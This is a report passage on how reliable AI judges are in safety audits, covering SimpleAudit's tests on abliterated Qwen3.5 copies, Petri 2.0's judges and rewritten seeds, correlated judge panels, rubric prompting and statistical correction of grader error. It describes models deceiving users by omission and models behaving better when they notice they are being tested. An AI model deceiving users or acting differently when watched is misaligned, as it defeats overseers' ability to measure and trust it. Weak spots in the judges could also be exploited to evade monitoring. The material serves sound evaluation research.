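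A judge can also pass this kind of test while missing much of the behaviour. Suppose the altered model lies in 60% of conversations and the ordinary one in 2%, and both mislead by omission in a further 30%. A judge that detects only lies will separate the two models. If the definition of deception then expands to include omissions, the judge will still separate them, but it will report a rate of 2% for the ordinary model when the true rate is 32%.

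Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) relied on such a contrast in *When No Benchmark Exists* because they had no human labels. They built a tool called SimpleAudit for cases such as a Norwegian public agency choosing between models when no safety benchmark exists in Norwegian. Its judge grades the severity of any failure in each conversation, and the software converts the grades to a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

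Gautam and colleagues compared ordinary Qwen3.5 models of three sizes with "abliterated" copies, which lack the internal feature that makes a model refuse harmful requests. They measured how well the scores separated the two versions using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scores higher than a randomly chosen run of the altered copy. Guessing would give 0.5. With the largest local model as both auditor and judge, the AUROC was 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00 for the three sizes. Each version had ten runs, so an AUROC of 0.98 means that about two of the 100 possible pairs were in the wrong order. With other reliable combinations of auditor and judge, the AUROC was at least 0.89.

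A judge that only counted refusals would probably also pass this test. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast covers only safety that comes from refusing requests. It would not show whether the judge can detect a model that deceives its user while appearing helpful.

Gautam and colleagues also ran the test on Petri 2.0. The dimension called "concerning", which covers concretely dangerous behaviour, separated the ordinary models from the altered ones with an AUROC above 0.99. But they set out to show only that at least one of Petri's 38 dimensions would pass all their checks. Some other dimensions failed because they measured something unrelated to safety or hardly ever registered anything. The result therefore supports using "concerning" scores to compare models but does not validate Petri's measure of deception.

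### How much the auditor, the judge and chance affect the score

A useful audit score should depend mainly on the target model. Gautam and colleagues ran many combinations of target, auditor and judge, and estimated how much each of the three affected SimpleAudit's scores. The table gives partial eta squared, which is the variation in scores due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation.

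| Factor | Local models only | With GPT-5 also as auditor and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Auditor | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Judge | 0.25 | 0.18 |

These figures are not shares of the total, so they need not add up to 1. If the factors' effects do not overlap, the first column implies that the target accounts for about 39% of the variation in scores, the auditor for 14% and the judge for 12%, with the rest unexplained. The target was the largest single influence but did not account for most of the variation, even though the targets included the deliberately unsafe copies.

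A judge that is equally strict with every target lowers all the scores without changing the differences between them. Gautam and colleagues argue that most of the variation between judges is of this kind, though they did not measure how much. The choice of auditor, however, can change those differences. When GPT-5 was the auditor, it made even the safe models fail so often that the differences between them almost disappeared.

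Gupta and colleagues found the opposite problem with the same model. When GPT-5 played out Bloom's scenarios for a quirk called "increasing pep", the altered and ordinary models' scores differed by only one point on the ten-point scale, compared with about six points with the other auditors. An auditor can therefore be too forceful for one behaviour and too weak for another, and human labels on the transcripts would not reveal either problem.

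Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* release (2026) reports no comparison of its judges' scores with human labels. For each target model, two auditors each ran all 181 seeds, and three judges scored each of the 362 resulting transcripts, for a total of 1,086 scores. Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour.

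Petri 2.0 also shows how a change to the scenarios can affect a score. Some models recognise that they are being tested and may behave better as a result, so Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a filter that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. Together, the changes reduced how often Claude models mentioned being tested by a median of 47%. Several models also took less drastic action on their own initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that this was likely because the opportunities to misbehave had become less obvious and some models had missed them. An evaluator who compared only the old and new scores might have concluded that the models had become more cautious.

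Repeating an audit shows how much its score varies by chance. Gautam and colleagues report that, for a safe model, the score from a single run typically differed by 8.3 points from the average of ten runs, while the average of nine runs differed by 0.9 points. They conclude that ten runs make the score stable to within about a point.

That conclusion is too optimistic, because the nine runs are also part of the ten-run set used for comparison. Leaving out one run moves the average by one-ninth of that run's distance from it, and one-ninth of 8.3 is 0.9. Any tool with the same spread between runs would give this result. The average of ten new runs would typically fall nearly 3 points from the model's long-run average. This experiment used only eight scenarios, while a later comparison of two model families used 36. In the later comparison, the two cells for which the paper gives a spread varied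 much less from run to run.

A judge can give the same transcript different scores on different runs. When Gupta and colleagues had each judge score the same transcripts five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably for some behaviours. But a judge can make the same mistake every time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of any judge on MT-Bench, 0.992, and the strongest bias towards responses in a particular position. Repeatability would also stay high if a judge kept applying an old definition after the evaluator changed it.

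### Why a panel adds few independent votes

Evaluators often use several judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out, but this works only if the judges make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on a language task. In the main version of the task, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people.

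Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that a panel is worth with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' mistakes, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. With the same correlation, adding more judges could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

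A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had erred independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those. Independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong, so unanimity was weaker evidence than it seems.

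A panel can still be useful. An evaluator without human labels cannot tell which judge is best, and the majority vote was more accurate than the nine judges' average of about 67.5%. Kohli also deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so a judge that sided with, for example, 45 people against 55 counted as wrong. Some of the shared mistakes may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. However, the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, where judges choose between two responses, as they often do in AI evaluations.

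If the mistakes of Petri 2.0's three judges were as closely correlated as those in Kohli's main test, the three would count as about 1.7 independent votes. If an evaluator redefined deception, all three judges might keep using the same old definition, and their agreement would make the result look more reliable than it was. Two established methods, one of which weights judges by accuracy, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared mistakes in Kohli's experiments, even with access to the right answers.

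### Five ways of prompting a judge

An evaluator can try to improve a single judge's instructions instead of adding judges. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five methods with expert scores. They used 235 school essays, 48 answers to specialist biology questions, 596 responses to harmful requests from HarmBench, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA.

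| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | One request contains the whole rubric | Most accurate overall |
| Metaprompting | A model first rewrites the rubric in more detail | Often added noise |
| List of items | The judge checks each required element separately and the program adds up the results | No consistent advantage, but may help small models or long lists |
| Criteria decomposition | A model splits the rubric into smaller, weighted criteria | Consistently less accurate than simpler methods |
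| Prompt optimisation | Software searches for the wording with the smallest error on artificial examples | Often less accurate, partly because it fitted the artificial examples too closely |

Dev and colleagues' headline result is that the single rubric reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. This reduction measures the benefit of a better judge, because the baseline graders used the same rubric with a different model. That model was either an open one trained to evaluate text or GPT-4.1 nano, which is small and general-purpose. The evidence for the simple prompt is that the four more elaborate methods did no better with the same judges.

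That evidence fits Hong and colleagues' finding that turning a rubric into a fixed checklist made little measurable difference for student essays. It comes from five older, non-reasoning models. In several cases the single rubric matched or beat non-experts at a tiny fraction of the cost, but only three people graded the essays and three the biology answers.

A single rubric is also easier to update when the criterion changes, because the evaluator only has to edit the text. With criteria decomposition or prompt optimisation, the evaluator would need new artificial examples scored under the new criterion, and would then have to repeat the search for the best weights or wording.

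### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

Solving the averaged form of Gupta and Joshi's equation for the true rate gives the correction for a grader's errors:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, the grader flagged 22% of them both before and after the criterion widened. The correction gives very different answers depending on which recall the evaluator uses:

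| | Recall from the old criterion | Recall from the new criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.617 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Calculation | 0.17 / 0.85 | 0.17 / 0.567 |
| Corrected rate | 20% | 30% |

Only the 30% is right under the new criterion. Evaluators cannot tell this from the formula, so they have to measure recall and specificity again with labels that follow the new criterion.

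New labels also add uncertainty. Suppose people relabel a random 200 of the 1,000 responses and find that 60 meet the new criterion. The 95% interval around the corrected rate would run from about 22% to 38%, while the 200 human labels alone would give a slightly narrower interval, about 24% to 36%. For a single target model, then, the correction may be no better than reporting the rate from the human labels.

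The correction saves work when evaluators can apply the same error rates to many target models, but doing so is risky because safety judges' accuracy can differ from one target model to another. Kohli also cites a mathematical result showing that if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no method of correcting its bias can more than halve the number of human labels needed.

The correction is especially fragile when the behaviour is rare. If a model deceives its user in 1% of conversations, a grader with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 will flag about 5.9% of all conversations, and most of those flags will be false. If the specificity is actually 0.96 but the evaluator believes it is 0.95, the grader will flag about 4.9%, and the formula will estimate a rate slightly below zero. Measuring specificity to within one percentage point requires well over a thousand labelled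 conversations without the behaviour, far more than the 40 transcripts and 50 scenarios in the human comparisons above.

### Modelling a grader's bias

The formula uses one recall and one specificity for all responses, but a grader may be harsher on some target models or questions than on others. The UK AI Security Institute's *Skewed Score* offers a way to estimate these differences. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to scores from people and judges on the same responses. In simplified form:

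underlying score = average + grader effect + target effect + (grader × target) effect

The underlying score is continuous, and the model also estimates the cutoffs that divide it into grades, such as 1 to 10. The grader effect measures how strict each grader is overall. The last term measures whether a grader treats one target differently from another, for example by favouring responses from its own model family.

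A judge's bias distorts a comparison between models only when it differs from one model to another. Suppose people give model A an average score of 7 and model B an average of 6. A judge that gives them 6 and 5 is strict but preserves A's one-point lead, while a judge that gives them 7 and 4 triples it. Both judges average 5.5 across the two models, so an evaluator who looked only at that figure could not tell which judge to trust.

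The regression is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect instead of a single estimate. If the whole range is close enough to zero, the evaluator can treat the judge and the people as equivalent in practice. Dubois and colleagues also use the regression to explain low agreement. In one of their examples, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between several graders, was below zero. It rose substantially when they adjusted for each grader's average strictness, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in strictness rather than noise.

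All of these examples use simulated data, so they show how to detect a bias but not how large such biases are in real judges. The method also treats the human scores as the standard. To test whether a judge's bias changed when a criterion was redefined, evaluators could add the criterion's version as another term in the regression, but they would need human scores under both versions.

AI 800-3, a publication from the US standards agency NIST, applies similar statistical models to the scores of 22 frontier AI models on three benchmarks. It found that in many cases the statistical models measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The benchmarks have answer keys, so the results do not cover judgements of open-ended behaviour.

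NIST has also drafted broader guidance on running automated benchmark evaluations of language models, AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to the draft, consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge. NIST invited comments on the initial public draft until 31 March 2026 and does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.
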